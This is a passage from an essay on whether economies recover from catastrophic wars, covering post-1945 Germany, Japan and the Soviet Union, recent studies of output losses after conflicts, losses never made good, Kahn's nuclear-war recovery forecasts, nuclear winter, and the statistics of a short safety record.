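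The western Allies soon scaled back dismantling. General Lucius Clay, the American deputy military governor, halted reparations deliveries to the French and Soviet zones in May 1946, and in September the American secretary of state promised help with rebuilding. A revised plan in August 1947 cut the British and American dismantling list to 859 plants. The Volkswagen factory, which the British had scheduled for removal as surplus, survived because the occupiers raised the limit on car production from 40,000 to 160,000 a year. The western Allies took only about 4% of West German industrial capital. Almost another 3% was lost because owners would not invest in or repair plants they expected to be dismantled.

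Rivalry with the Soviet Union was one reason for the change. But American officials had already argued during the war that Western Europe could not recover without German industry, and officers on the ground had to find food for hungry people in the cities.

Harrison contrasts this with the settlement after the First World War.

| After 1918 | After 1945 |
|---|---|
| The conflicts behind the war remained | The aggressors were completely defeated |
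| Collective punishment | Trials of individuals |
| Heavy debts between countries | No war debts or reparations, then Marshall aid |
| No leading power | The richest country took the lead |
| Trade barriers | Institutions to reduce tariffs and discrimination |

The right-hand column describes 1945 too favorably. The Allies expelled millions of Germans from their homes as a collective punishment, and the Soviet Union took very large reparations. Still, the contrast plausibly helps explain why defeated countries recovered about twice as fast after the second war as after the first. It can't be the whole reason, because other things had changed too. For example, governments in Western Europe kept their wartime controls for a while after 1945 and so avoided the acute shortages and runaway inflation that had followed 1918.

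### The Soviet Union as a test

The Soviet Union refused Marshall aid and made no reforms, yet it regained its pre-war output per head by 1948. Harrison finds that its institutions had changed only for the worse, with more secrecy, more forced labour and a heavier military burden. So neither American money nor free markets can have been necessary, at least for returning to the pre-war level of output.

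He attributes the recovery partly to the backlog of unused potential left by the war, the purges and collectivization. But many countries never use such a backlog. He argues that the Soviet Union did because Stalin had become better at repression. During the Great Terror of 1937, Stalin wanted to eliminate disloyal citizens but could not tell who they were, since everyone professed loyalty. He had people, including many talented managers and engineers, killed because of their class background or past associations. The German invasion then gave millions of people a real choice of sides. After 1945 Stalin could judge them by what they had done, and no longer needed to paralyse the economy with mass terror.

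This argument about repression is ingenious but hard to test. It rests largely on Communist Party disciplinary files and a study of Ukraine, and nobody has measured how much selective repression added to output. The repression was also selective only in a relative sense, since the government exiled entire national minorities. Part of the recovery has a simpler explanation. Harrison found that Soviet productivity suffered most in the switches from peace to war and back again, so some of the growth after 1946 came from factories settling into peacetime work, as in Germany.

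The Soviet Union also got help of a kind by taking reparations from Germany. At Potsdam in 1945 the Allies set the total at $20 billion, half of it for the Soviet Union. That half was nominally three times what Britain received in Marshall aid. Most of the burden fell on East Germany. By one estimate, the Soviet Union and Poland took 30% of the industrial capital that had survived there. *The Audit of Defeat* puts East German industrial capital more than 40% above its pre-war level in 1944 and about a fifth below it in 1948.

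How much the Soviet economy gained from reparations is less clear, but the production function suggests a limit. The war destroyed about a quarter of Soviet physical assets, which would lower output by some 9%, so replacing all of them could have added back no more than that. Dismantled factories that arrived in 1946 also had little time to contribute by 1948. Reparations probably sped up the recovery but were not its main cause.

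### The six recovery conditions

Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union differed in their governments, their damage and the help they got, but six conditions held to some degree in all three. Judgments about which of these conditions were necessary are provisional, because proving necessity takes cases where people failed to recover. A successful recovery can show that a condition was unnecessary if the country managed without it.

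- Many survivors: necessary, though nobody knows how many. Investment can replace machines but not workers, so total output stays down until the population recovers. The Soviet Union lost the largest share of its people among the three and still regained its output per head first. Hiroshima lost an even larger share, but the rest of Japan could supply new residents.

- Surviving knowledge: almost certainly necessary, but the evidence is indirect because none of the three countries lost it. The nearest thing to a test is the rest of Eastern Europe. Murder, expulsion and flight left many firms there without their owners or the skills to run them, and Vonyó blames the loss of people and skills for much of the region's weak reconstruction.

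- Usable equipment and land: equipment was helpful, and land or some other source of food was necessary. Losing even half of all capital costs only a fifth of output in the standard model, and people can rebuild it. They can't wait years for food. West Germany got through its worst winters on imports, which would not have been possible if farms everywhere had failed.

- An end to the destruction: necessary for a full recovery, but not for a partial one. Soviet output rose from 1942 to 1945 while the war went on. If fighting had destroyed another 5% of capital every year in the earlier example, output would have settled at about 71 instead of returning to 100.

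- An authority that wanted recovery: necessary at least in the weak sense that those in charge must not prevent it. Stalin's rule shows that they need not be democratic or humane. In Germany and Japan they were not even local, since foreign armies governed both countries in the first years of peace. German industry stayed depressed while the Allies meant to restrain it and revived once they changed their minds, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Steel output, for example, never came close to the Allied limit before late 1948, so shortages were holding it back more than the rules were. The occupiers' decision to repair the railways probably did more good than raising the limits.

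- An undamaged outside world: very helpful, and possibly necessary. It supplied food to Germany, and even coal, which ships carried across the Atlantic in 1946 and 1947. It also supplied customers. Redding and Sturm (2008), in *The Costs of Remoteness*, found that West German cities near the new border with the East grew much more slowly than other West German cities after they lost their nearby markets. The Soviet Union came closest to recovering alone, but it had German factories to strip, and none of the three had to rebuild in a world where every other country was in ruins too.

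## Looking for wars and losses that were never made good

Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union show that a country can recover quickly from a terrible war, but we can't infer from them how often that happens, because three famous successes are not a fair sample.

### The phoenix factor

The best-known argument that countries usually recover from major wars comes from the political scientists Organski and Kugler. In *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977), they traced the power of winners, losers and neutral countries after major wars, in 32 cases. War made little lasting difference to winners and neutrals. Losers fell behind at first but then sped up, and after 15 to 20 years they had regained their old standing. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the phoenix factor.

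Regaining its old standing is a fairly demanding test for a country, since other countries have been growing in the meantime. It is closer to returning to the prewar trend than to the prewar level. But 32 cases from major wars are weak evidence about smaller wars or poorer countries.

In 1989 *Exploring the “Phoenix Factor” with the Collective Goods Perspective* tested the economist Mancur Olson's argument that defeat can help an economy by breaking up the lobbies and cartels that protect their members from competition. Developed countries that suffered heavier economic destruction tended to recover faster, but the destruction of political structures explained nothing further. Catch-up growth alone would produce roughly the same link between economic destruction and faster recovery.

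Jacek Kugler later helped narrow the original claim. In *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), he, Kook Kang and colleagues studied the most severe international and civil wars since 1920. Every country that fought regained the population it had lost, or more. Economic recovery depended on how developed the country had been. The most developed countries recovered within a generation, less developed ones regained only part of their pre-war economic performance, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty traps.

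A poverty trap is a state in which people are too poor to save their way out. The model economy used earlier shows how a war could push a country into one. Losing half its capital cut its output from 100 to 79, and replacing worn-out capital then takes 7.5 a year. If people need 70 a year to stay alive and fit for work, they can invest up to 9, and the economy can recover. If they need 72, they can invest only about 7, so capital keeps shrinking and output falls a little every year. A country that needs 72 is only slightly poorer than one that needs 70, and both got by comfortably before the war, but only the one that needs 70 can recover.

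This also helps explain what Kugler and colleagues found about foreign aid. Aid was incidental to recovery in the most developed countries and could prompt it in less developed ones, but in the least developed it worked only if it was massive and sustained. In the model, a country whose people need 80 a year can't feed itself after the war. Foreigners would have to supply about 8 a year, a tenth of its output, just to stop the decline. Marshall aid was 2.5% of its recipients' output.

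### Output after an average war

Several newer studies cover far more wars, most of them much smaller than the world wars. They compare a country's output with an estimate of what it would have been in peacetime, so they test whether output returned to trend.

Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, used data on 60 countries from 1870 to 2023. They looked separately at "war sites", countries with fighting on their own soil, and compared each one's output with its pre-war path. In a war of average intensity, the killed, wounded, missing and captured add up to 2% of the country's population. Output is nearly 10% below trend about four years after such a war starts, still 5% below after eight, and takes about 12 years to recover fully. Leaving out the world wars doesn't change the pattern.

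Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, found no recovery. They compared countries that took part in 135 conflicts over the past 75 years with countries in the same region that stayed at peace. Output was 3.3% lower in the first year and 16% lower after ten, with little sign of levelling off. Their headline figure of 12% is an average over the whole period, so it understates the loss by the end.

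A chapter of the International Monetary Fund's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* addresses the same question. In it, Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) estimate the loss at about 3% at the start of a conflict and 7% within five years. They compared countries where a conflict had just begun, after at least five years of peace, with countries free of conflict throughout the period studied. *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, the fuller account they published in September (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026), covers 170 conflict outbreaks since 1946 and puts the loss after ten years at about 11%.

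Readers may find slightly different figures for two of these studies. *The Economic Consequences of War* reports a fall of 13% and covers 115 conflicts and 145 countries in the version circulated by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The economist Rustam Jamilov gave 12%, 135 conflicts and 115 countries when he discussed the work at an Oxford workshop in June (Jamilov 2026), so those figures seem to be the current ones. The study by Federle and colleagues reports "close to 10 percent" in its final version, published in the *American Economic Review*. Benmelech and Monteiro describe an earlier draft as covering only wars between states, so older figures from that project may not be comparable.

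Chupilkin and Kóczán (2022), in *The economic consequences of war*, counted time from the end of each war instead of the start. They used a database of almost 400 wars since 1816, though only 133 cases had complete figures for income per head. For each country at war they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of peaceful countries that had resembled it before the war. A year after a war on its own soil, a country's income per head was over 7 percentage points behind the control, and what happened after that depended on the kind of war.

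| Study | Wars covered | Early loss | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federle and colleagues | war sites among 60 countries, 1870–2023 | nearly 10%, about 4 years after the start | 5% after 8 years; none after about 12 |
| Benmelech and Monteiro | 135 conflicts in the past 75 years | 3.3% in the first year | 16% ten years after the start |
| Balima and colleagues | 170 conflict outbreaks, 1946–2024 | 7% within 5 years of the start | about 11% ten years after the start |
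| Chupilkin and Kóczán | wars on a country's own soil since 1816; income per head | over 7 points, a year after the end | 5 years after the end: about 10 points for civil wars, 2 for wars between states |

The ten years in "no recovery after ten years" include the war itself, which makes the finding less bleak than it sounds. The conflicts that Benmelech and Monteiro studied had a median length of three years but an average of about ten, so some countries were still fighting in year ten and others had only just stopped.

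Germany would not look like a phoenix by this measure either. In 1950, eleven years after it invaded Poland, its output per head was still 16% below the pre-war level, and further below the pre-war trend. Organski and Kugler expected losers to recover in 15 to 20 years, so a study that stops after ten can't refute them, because it would count a slow recovery as a failure. The 2013 study is the better test because it allowed a whole generation for recovery, and it still found countries that had not recovered.

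The data probably also leave out some of the worst cases. Federle and colleagues identified 694 outbreaks of war in particular countries but had the economic figures they needed for only about 220. Chupilkin and Kóczán's cases with complete data include a larger share of rich countries and short wars than their full sample, and they think this, if anything, makes their estimates of the damage too low.

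### Why 1945 went better

The clearest difference is between civil wars and wars between states. Five years after a war between states on its own soil, a country's income per head was about 2 points behind Chupilkin and Kóczán's control, which is close to full recovery. After civil wars the gap was still about 10 points. Benmelech and Monteiro also found that civil wars reduced total output more, by 18% ten years after the start, compared with 10% for wars between states. Recovery within a few years of peace is therefore fairly normal after the kind of war that ended in 1945, but that kind of war has become rare. Of the conflicts in Benmelech and Monteiro's sample, 78% took place within a state.

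Civil wars also tend to restart. Balima and colleagues found that fighting resumed within five years in about 40% of the post-1945 cases they examined, and output in those countries did not recover. Where peace held, output rose by about 3.9% over five years relative to countries at peace, which made up only about half the loss. Chupilkin and Kóczán found that 58% of civil wars were followed by another war within six years. They excluded wars in quick succession from their main estimates, so the 10-point gap after civil wars comes from countries that stayed at peace.

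Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because renewed fighting ruins a recovery and a poor recovery gives people more reason to fight. Balima and colleagues found that countries that relapsed tended to have slower growth, higher inflation and less aid than those that stayed at peace, and they treat these results as correlations.

Poverty is a less certain explanation than the 2013 study suggests. When Benmelech and Monteiro divided countries at the median income, output fell by similar amounts in both halves, though investment fell by 19% in the poorer half and only 2.9% in the richer. This may be compatible with poverty traps, because the richer half includes many countries with middling incomes, while the countries that recovered quickly after 1945 were among the most industrialized in the world. The larger fall in investment in the poorer half also suggests that output in the two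 groups could diverge after the ten years they studied.

Outside help differed too, and was sometimes larger after civil wars than after the Second World War. In the first five years after their wars, Bosnia and Rwanda received aid worth about 20% of their output a year, eight times the Marshall plan's share. Both grew fast. Bosnia's output rose by 24.5% a year, from a very low base, and its private foreign creditors also wrote off about 70% of what it owed them. Balima and colleagues chose to examine six rapid recoveries, including these two, so the cases show that fast growth can accompany large amounts of aid, but not what aid usually achieves. West Germany and Japan were totally defeated and then occupied, which left no one able to restart the fighting. Few countries are in that position after a civil war.

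Losing a war also seems to worsen the economic damage. Ten years after a war began, countries that lost had 21% less output than countries at peace, while winners had no statistically significant loss. Benmelech and Monteiro could identify a winner in only 45% of conflicts. Germany and Japan were completely defeated, so their recoveries are unusual even among countries that lost.

### What the failures add to the recovery conditions

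The failures show that some of the six recovery conditions are not enough on their own. In half the wars Federle and colleagues recorded, no more than 0.15% of the population was killed, wounded, missing or captured. Nearly everyone survived, the world's technical knowledge was untouched, and most other countries were at peace. Yet many of the countries in these studies still had not returned to trend a decade later. The Soviet Union, by contrast, lost 13.5% of its people and regained its pre-war output per head in three years. Heavier casualties do go with deeper falls in output, but a high survival rate doesn't ensure recovery.

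The end of the destruction also looks more important here than it did in the three successes. People have little reason to rebuild unless they expect peace to last. Balima and colleagues found no clear fall in their measure of uncertainty after conflicts ended. Rebuilding central Hiroshima depended on a similar expectation, that other people would come back.

Mill's account of recovery needs qualifying for the same reason. Like the standard growth model, it implies that people invest more when capital is scarce, but Balima and colleagues found little support for this. After conflicts ended, employment recovered as soldiers and refugees returned, but capital and productivity did no better than in countries that had never been at war. Firms within 20 kilometres of past fighting hired more workers without replacing their lost equipment. Exporters and firms with healthier finances did better.

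Benmelech and Monteiro traced the problem to credit. A firm usually borrows against its buildings and machines, so when a war destroys them, the firm can borrow less. Ten years after the start of a conflict, bank lending was 24% lower after inflation, a bigger drop than in output. Interest rates on loans hadn't fallen, as they would have if firms had simply stopped wanting to borrow. Usable equipment that survives a war therefore helps firms borrow to replace what was lost, an effect the growth model leaves out.

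There is also new evidence on whether the authorities wanted recovery. Benmelech and Monteiro cite a study of bombed German cities by Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm, who found that West German cities soon returned to their old growth but East German ones did not. Until 1945 the two halves had the same government and economy, and the same enemy bombed them. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union took much more equipment out of the East, but in both parts the occupiers' decisions mattered more than the bombs. After many civil wars, no single authority controls the whole country. Where the government lost to rebels, income per head fell up to 17 points behind the synthetic control.

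None of these studies can test how countries recover when the outside world is damaged too. Federle and colleagues found that a country loses about 2% of its output if its pre-war imports from the war site were worth 3% of its own output. Countries that neither traded with the war site nor bordered it were hardly affected. So the countries that failed to recover did so while most of the world economy was working normally. We can't tell from their experience how much worse recovery would go if most of the world economy were disrupted, as might happen after a nuclear war.

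### What the Second World War destroyed for good

A decade of lost output is serious, but it might still be made good later. Other losses from the Second World War can't be, and they happened in the same countries whose output recovered so well. Statistics organized by country are badly suited to finding these losses. Federle and colleagues, for instance, assign every war to countries within today's borders. This is sensible for comparing output over time, but data organized this way has no separate entry for a people without a state of its own.

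The dead are the simplest example of a loss that was never made good. When Kugler and colleagues write that every country made good its demographic losses, they mean that other people were born or moved in. That is a real recovery for the country as an economy and a state, but not for the 26.6 million people the Soviet Union lost or for the families who had expected them home.

Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Poland had about 3.3 million Jewish inhabitants before the war, nearly a tenth of its population, and about nine in ten of them died. Most of the survivors emigrated, and towns where Yiddish had been an everyday language lost almost everyone who spoke it. The world's Jewish population was about 16.5 million in 1939 and has still not quite recovered to that level after more than eighty years, although the world's total population has more than tripled.

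*Social Structure and Development* (Daron Acemoglu, Tarek Hassan and James Robinson, 2011) compares German-occupied parts of Russia where many Jews had lived with occupied parts where few had, and uses unoccupied territory to allow for other differences between the two. The cities where the Holocaust was most severe grew less in the following decades. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the worst-affected areas were poorer and gave more support to communist candidates.

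Acemoglu and his colleagues suggest that the murders shrank the middle class, since Jews in Russia had worked mainly in trade, the professions and other white-collar jobs. They say they can't rule out other causes. Jews were only a small share of the population in most of these places, so such large and lasting effects are surprising. If the result is right, it contrasts sharply with the recovery of Japan's bombed cities, where most of the missing residents were alive and could return.

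A loss of this kind barely shows in national output. Suppose a minority is a tenth of a country's population and earns the average income. If the government murders all of them, total output falls by about a tenth, and an economy growing by 4% a year recovers that in under three years. Output per head need not fall, and it can rise if the rest of the population takes over the victims' homes and workshops.

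The Soviet Union also lost many more men than women. Its 1959 census counted about 94 million men and 115 million women, a gap of roughly 21 million, compared with about 7 million in 1939. In *The Lasting Effect of Sex Ratio Imbalance on Marriage and Family*, Elizabeth Brainerd (2017) used archival records to study the effect on women in Russia. Where men were scarcer, women were less likely to marry and had fewer children. A larger share of births were outside marriage, and wives had less bargaining power with their husbands. These effects lasted for years, and government policy probably made them worse by encouraging births outside marriage and penalizing divorce. Soviet output per head had passed its 1938 level in 1948, when many of these women were still in their twenties.

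Some people who survived the war uninjured still suffered permanent losses. Chupilkin and Kóczán cite research by Andrea Ichino and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer on Germans and Austrians who were about ten years old during the war. They got less schooling than similar children in Switzerland and Sweden, and their loss of earnings was still measurable up to forty years later. By then West Germany had been one of the world's richest countries for decades. Balima and colleagues found, in data from 41 countries, that people over fifty who had lived through a war had worse health, memory and other mental abilities.

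Countries can also lose political freedom after a war. Federle and colleagues found that wars tend to be followed by lasting declines in media freedom, judicial independence and the fairness of elections, mostly in the countries where the fighting took place. The change was much more drastic in Eastern Europe after 1945. Governments backed by the Soviet Union ruled Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and East Germany until 1989, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained independence only in 1991.

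Communist rule ended, so by Bostrom's or Ord's standard the loss was recoverable. But a Czech who was 25 when the communists took power in 1948 was 66 when they lost it. For that person and millions of others, the loss was close to permanent. Economies could still grow while it lasted. East German output per head regained the pre-war national average in about 1960, and in August 1961 the East German government began building a wall through Berlin to stop its citizens from leaving.

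## Allowing for luck and for nuclear weapons

The Second World War ended within weeks of the first atomic bomb test. The United States had built the bomb much as it built its tanks and aircraft, with engineers, chemical companies, vast amounts of electricity and more than 100,000 workers. Nuclear weapons are so much a product of industrialization that a full-scale nuclear war would count as one of its disasters. No such war has happened, so the recovery figures do not include one.

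This is a problem for step 3 of the comforting argument, the claim that the disasters of industrialization were bounded. The harm may have stayed limited because industrial societies are so hard to destroy that no war could have damaged them permanently, or because the fighting stopped when it did, the Allies won and nobody has fought a nuclear war since. Good luck in one century is no reason to expect it in the next, so an analogy with AI works only if the first explanation is right.

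The evidence that industrial societies are tough, such as the survival of Germany's scattered factories, comes from conventional bombing. In 1959 a Defense Department scientist told Congress that a single 10-megaton bomb would collapse brick apartment buildings up to seven miles away. Scattering factories around a city would protect very little against such weapons.

### Herman Kahn's forecast

American planners looked to 1945 for guidance anyway. The government's wartime bombing survey found that German civilians kept working efficiently under air attack as long as they had the means. Its study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki reached gloomier conclusions, but according to the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, most later disaster researchers still took comfort from the surveys.

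The best-known forecast came from Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, a research organization that worked closely with the US Air Force. Kahn and about 20 colleagues spent an average of four months each on RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958). He presented the results at the hearings printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959).

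Kahn divided the United States into an "A country", the 50 to 100 largest cities, and a "B country", everything else. The B country had well over 100 million people and a great deal of wealth. Kahn thought that even if an attack completely destroyed the A country, the B country could probably survive and rebuild it in about ten years. He expected that, with reasonable preparations, national output would return to about half its pre-war level in the first year and recover fully in 5 to 15 years. If a third of the population had died, half the old output would give each survivor about three quarters as much as before.

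His precedent was the Soviet Union. According to a digest of his work, Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, German armies had occupied land that held 40% of the Soviet population and industry, and the country had lost a third of its wealth, but it had rebuilt in six years.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn paired death tolls with recovery times under the title "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". The middle column below adds each death toll as a share of the 180 million Americans alive in 1960.

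| Deaths | Share of US population | Years for the economy to recuperate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 |
| 10 million | 6% | 5 |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 |
| 80 million | 44% | 50 |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 |

Kahn wanted to show that some nuclear wars would be far worse than others, and that it was therefore worth preparing to limit the damage. His estimates of recovery time look cautious for the smaller wars. He allowed ten years to recover from the loss of 11% of the population, but the Soviet Union lost 13.5% in the Second World War and regained its output per head in three years.

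The last two rows differ from the others because Kahn had no precedent for a modern economy recovering from such large losses, and the 1945 cases cannot supply one. Up to 40 million deaths, his table gives a recovery time of roughly one year for every two million dead, and beyond that the time grows only a little faster. The table shows eventual recovery at every death toll, even with nearly nine Americans in ten dead.

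Kahn said in his testimony about the ten-year estimate that "we have no faith in that calculation", and that nobody knew whether it was too optimistic or too pessimistic. His team had considered fallout, the loss of the cities and the death of a third of the population separately, but had never examined the effects of all three together, as they would occur in a real war. He thought the interactions would probably not be crucial in an attack of the size Congress was considering, but was certain that they would matter in a much larger one.

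The forecast also depended on what people would be willing to eat. Fallout contains strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones and can cause cancer. Kahn proposed grading food by contamination, reserving the cleanest for children and pregnant women and allowing the worst only to people over 40 or 50, who would probably die of something else before a cancer developed. If the public refused contaminated food, he said, the country would not recover quickly. He also expected the analysis to go out of date, and said a war in 1975 or 2000 might be almost as cataclysmic as the most pessimistic scientists feared.

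### Jack Hirshleifer's survey of past disasters

In *Disaster and Recovery: A Historical Survey*, written for RAND in April 1963, the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied major modern disasters and the recoveries that followed. He found that an economy could collapse without any visible destruction of resources. In a passage reproduced in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2021), he named threats to property and a breakdown in the use of money as two causes he had observed. Occupied Germany before the currency reform fits the second well.

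Two years later Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, applied the history to nuclear war. He expected hardship but concluded that the record did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. He also studied the Black Death, which killed a far larger share of Western Europe's population than either world war did.

Hirshleifer's own findings give some reason to doubt his conclusion. If a breakdown of property or money can ruin an economy whose factories are intact, then counting the factories that survive a nuclear war will not show whether the economy can recover. He had similarly warned in *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* that the social and political effects of very heavy bombing might outweigh the material ones, because survivors might leave valuable resources idle or misuse them.

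*Social Effects of Nuclear War* argued that Germany and Hiroshima had recovered because they had a stable political order and aid from American forces and surrounding populations, and that survivors of a thermonuclear war in the United States could count on neither. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, published in 1979 by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, was less definite. It concluded that even a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy in favourable circumstances, but that recovery would depend on whether the survivors could organize themselves. The survivors would also be disproportionately rural and lack some key industrial and technical skills. The disagreement was mostly about whether the conditions that made the recoveries after 1945 possible would exist after a nuclear war.

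### Nuclear winter and famine

Kahn knew that his team had not properly studied the environmental effects of large fires. American officials were still seeking studies of the long-term effects on health and the environment in the 1960s, according to the National Security Archive (2017), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. By 1982 the world's arsenals had grown to about 50,000 warheads, with 1.6 million times the explosive yield of the Hiroshima bomb, Schell (1982) wrote in *The Fate of the Earth*. There are roughly 12,000 warheads today.

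In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and chill the continents for months. This effect, which became known as nuclear winter, changed forecasts of nuclear war because the harm would spread beyond the countries at war.

Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the most widely cited estimate of the resulting famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They used a climate model to estimate the cooling from several possible amounts of soot, then crop and fishery models to estimate how much food people could still produce. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The war kills about 360 million people directly, and more than five billion starve by the end of the second year. That is over 60% of humanity,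 about four times the 15% at which Muehlhauser said he would begin to worry seriously.

Those estimated deaths depend heavily on assumptions about trade and soot. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, so those with plenty would not feed the others. The amount of soot is even more disputed. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years, so the climate would hardly change. Others objected that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. Scientists cannot settle the dispute over soot by experiment, and it may be the largest uncertainty about recovery from nuclear war.

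If the severe estimates are roughly right, they undermine the comparison with 1945. West Germany survived its worst winters on imported food. Kahn also counted on foreign food, expecting Argentina to produce dairy products for the United States while American soil was contaminated. A nuclear winter would cause harvests to fail in many unbombed countries just when the bombed ones needed their food.

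### Would the survivors rebuild?

Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive, so the collapse would be permanent only if neither they nor their descendants restored an industrial civilization. In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined a very pessimistic case in which survivors lost both industry and farming and had to live by hunting and gathering.

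Rodriguez thought it very likely that people would invent farming again, because they had invented it independently in several parts of the world. The industrial revolution happened only once and may have depended on lucky circumstances, so she was less confident that it would happen again, though still fairly optimistic. She expected the survivors' descendants to have fewer easily reached fuels and minerals than people had the first time, but they would also have books, tools, engines to take apart and the knowledge that such things were possible. She guessed that they would need 100 to 3,700 years to regain current technology in the best case, and 1,000 to 33,000 years in a pessimistic one.

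From these times she estimated the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%. She calculated the chance that a natural disaster would wipe out humanity first, using a rate of about one in 870,000 each year. Over 33,000 years that adds up to a little under 4%. Her estimate treats natural extinction as the only thing that could stop a recovery. If people could also stay poor indefinitely, or destroy themselves while rebuilding, the true chance is lower by an unknown amount.

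Some readers thought Rodriguez overestimated how long recovery would take. One argued that survivors could rebuild in about 200 years, because they would have old machines and diagrams and would not have to repeat the slow work of inventing things. Others thought she was too optimistic about resources. Earlier generations have already burned the most accessible coal and oil and mined the most accessible phosphate rock, which farmers need for fertilizer. Without cheap energy, output might grow no faster than population, and people would stay as poor as nearly everyone was before 1800. Rodriguez later raised her estimate of the risk of stagnation, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

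Time also matters because the people who restarted the factories after 1945 had worked in them before the war. If a recovery took longer than a lifetime, nobody alive would have seen an industrial economy work, and people would have only what the survivors had taught and preserved. So nuclear war is probably recoverable by the standards of Bostrom and Ord, but the evidence for this is mostly arguments about farming, fuel and books, and the record of 1945 adds little to it.

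### Two wars and eighty years

Anyone who wants to rely on the record alone can calculate how much it supports. Suppose every world war has the same chance p of an irrecoverable outcome, and that the wars are independent of one another. The chance that n wars all end without such an outcome is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often look for the largest p that would still produce the observed record at least 5% of the time, which is called the upper limit at 95% confidence. For two wars:

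(1 − p)² = 0.05, so p = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

A chance of up to about 78% per war is therefore compatible with what happened. The actual chance may have been far lower, but two good outcomes are too few to rule out a very high risk.

| Record without an irrecoverable outcome | Trials | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The two world wars | 2 | 78% per war |
| The six events since 1800 on Muehlhauser's list | 6 | 39% per event |
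| Years since the first nuclear weapons | 80 | 3.7% per year |

The last row looks better but covers a much shorter period. At 3.7% a year, the chance of an irrecoverable outcome within 80 years would be 95%. To bring the limit for world wars down to 1% per war, humanity would have to recover from about 300 of them.

The assumptions are all doubtful. The Second World War grew out of the First, so they were not independent trials. Neither superpower had enough nuclear weapons to threaten civilization in the late 1940s. Counting from the mid-1950s instead gives about 70 years and a limit of 4.2%. The risk was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in 1995, so a single yearly figure is at best an average.

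The answer also depends on what one believed beforehand. Someone who began by thinking every value of p equally likely would expect a 25% chance of disaster in a third war after two good outcomes, and a 1.2% chance in the next year after 80 good years. Someone who already knew why factories and skills survive conventional bombing would rightly start with a much lower figure for the world wars. Most of the confidence that a conventional world war is recoverable has to come from understanding such causes, because two cases can add very little.

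There is no comparable understanding of nuclear war. The yearly risk of an irrecoverable outcome is the chance of a nuclear war that year multiplied by the chance that the world could not recover from it. The 80 years without a nuclear war are only weak evidence about the first chance. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of getting through 80 years without one. There are no cases from which to estimate the second chance, since the United States used only two bombs in 1945, against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

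### A false alarm in 1979

Near misses are some further evidence of how much luck was involved. On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence and at other American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Officers alerted missile crews, and fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated this and later false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1980.

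The safeguards arguably worked, because the system had independent sensors and people used them. But the alarm came when nobody in Washington expected a Soviet attack, and officers might have interpreted it differently in a crisis. Historians can count such alarms, but nobody can measure how close each one came to causing a war, and the odds of surviving them all depend on that. If there were ten alarms and each had a 1% chance of causing a war, the world had a 90% chance of avoiding one. If each had a 10% chance, the world's chance of avoiding war was only 35%.

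Some contemporaries expected worse. Kahn feared a cataclysm by 2000, and in an extract published in 1960 he called it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. The superpowers began to limit their arsenals by treaty in the 1970s, as he had recommended, so he may have been right about the danger of an uncontrolled race. He may also have overestimated it.

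### The anthropic shadow

A clean record can also mislead because only those who survived can look back on it, a bias called an observation selection effect. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom applied the idea to extinction in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argued that people who simply count the disasters in their own past will tend to underestimate the frequency of those that would have prevented them from existing, such as large asteroid impacts.

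Suppose there are 1,000 planets with people on them. A certain kind of disaster strikes half of them, and wherever it strikes it has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Of the 500 planets struck, 50 still have people afterwards, so 550 planets remain inhabited. Historians on only 50 of those, or 9%, will find such a disaster in their past. The true rate was 50%, so an estimate based on these planets' histories would be too low by a factor of 5.5. The deadlier the disaster, the larger the error, and if it always killed everyone, no historian would find a case.

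Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is not a bias in how people should estimate risk. For example, suppose someone in 1945 thought it equally likely that nuclear weapons posed no threat to humanity's survival or had a 90% chance of ending it within 80 years. If that person is still alive 80 years later, they should lower the probability of the dangerous possibility from 50% to about 9%, because only a tenth of dangerous worlds would have lasted that long. They could not have made this calculation if they had died, but that does not make it wrong.

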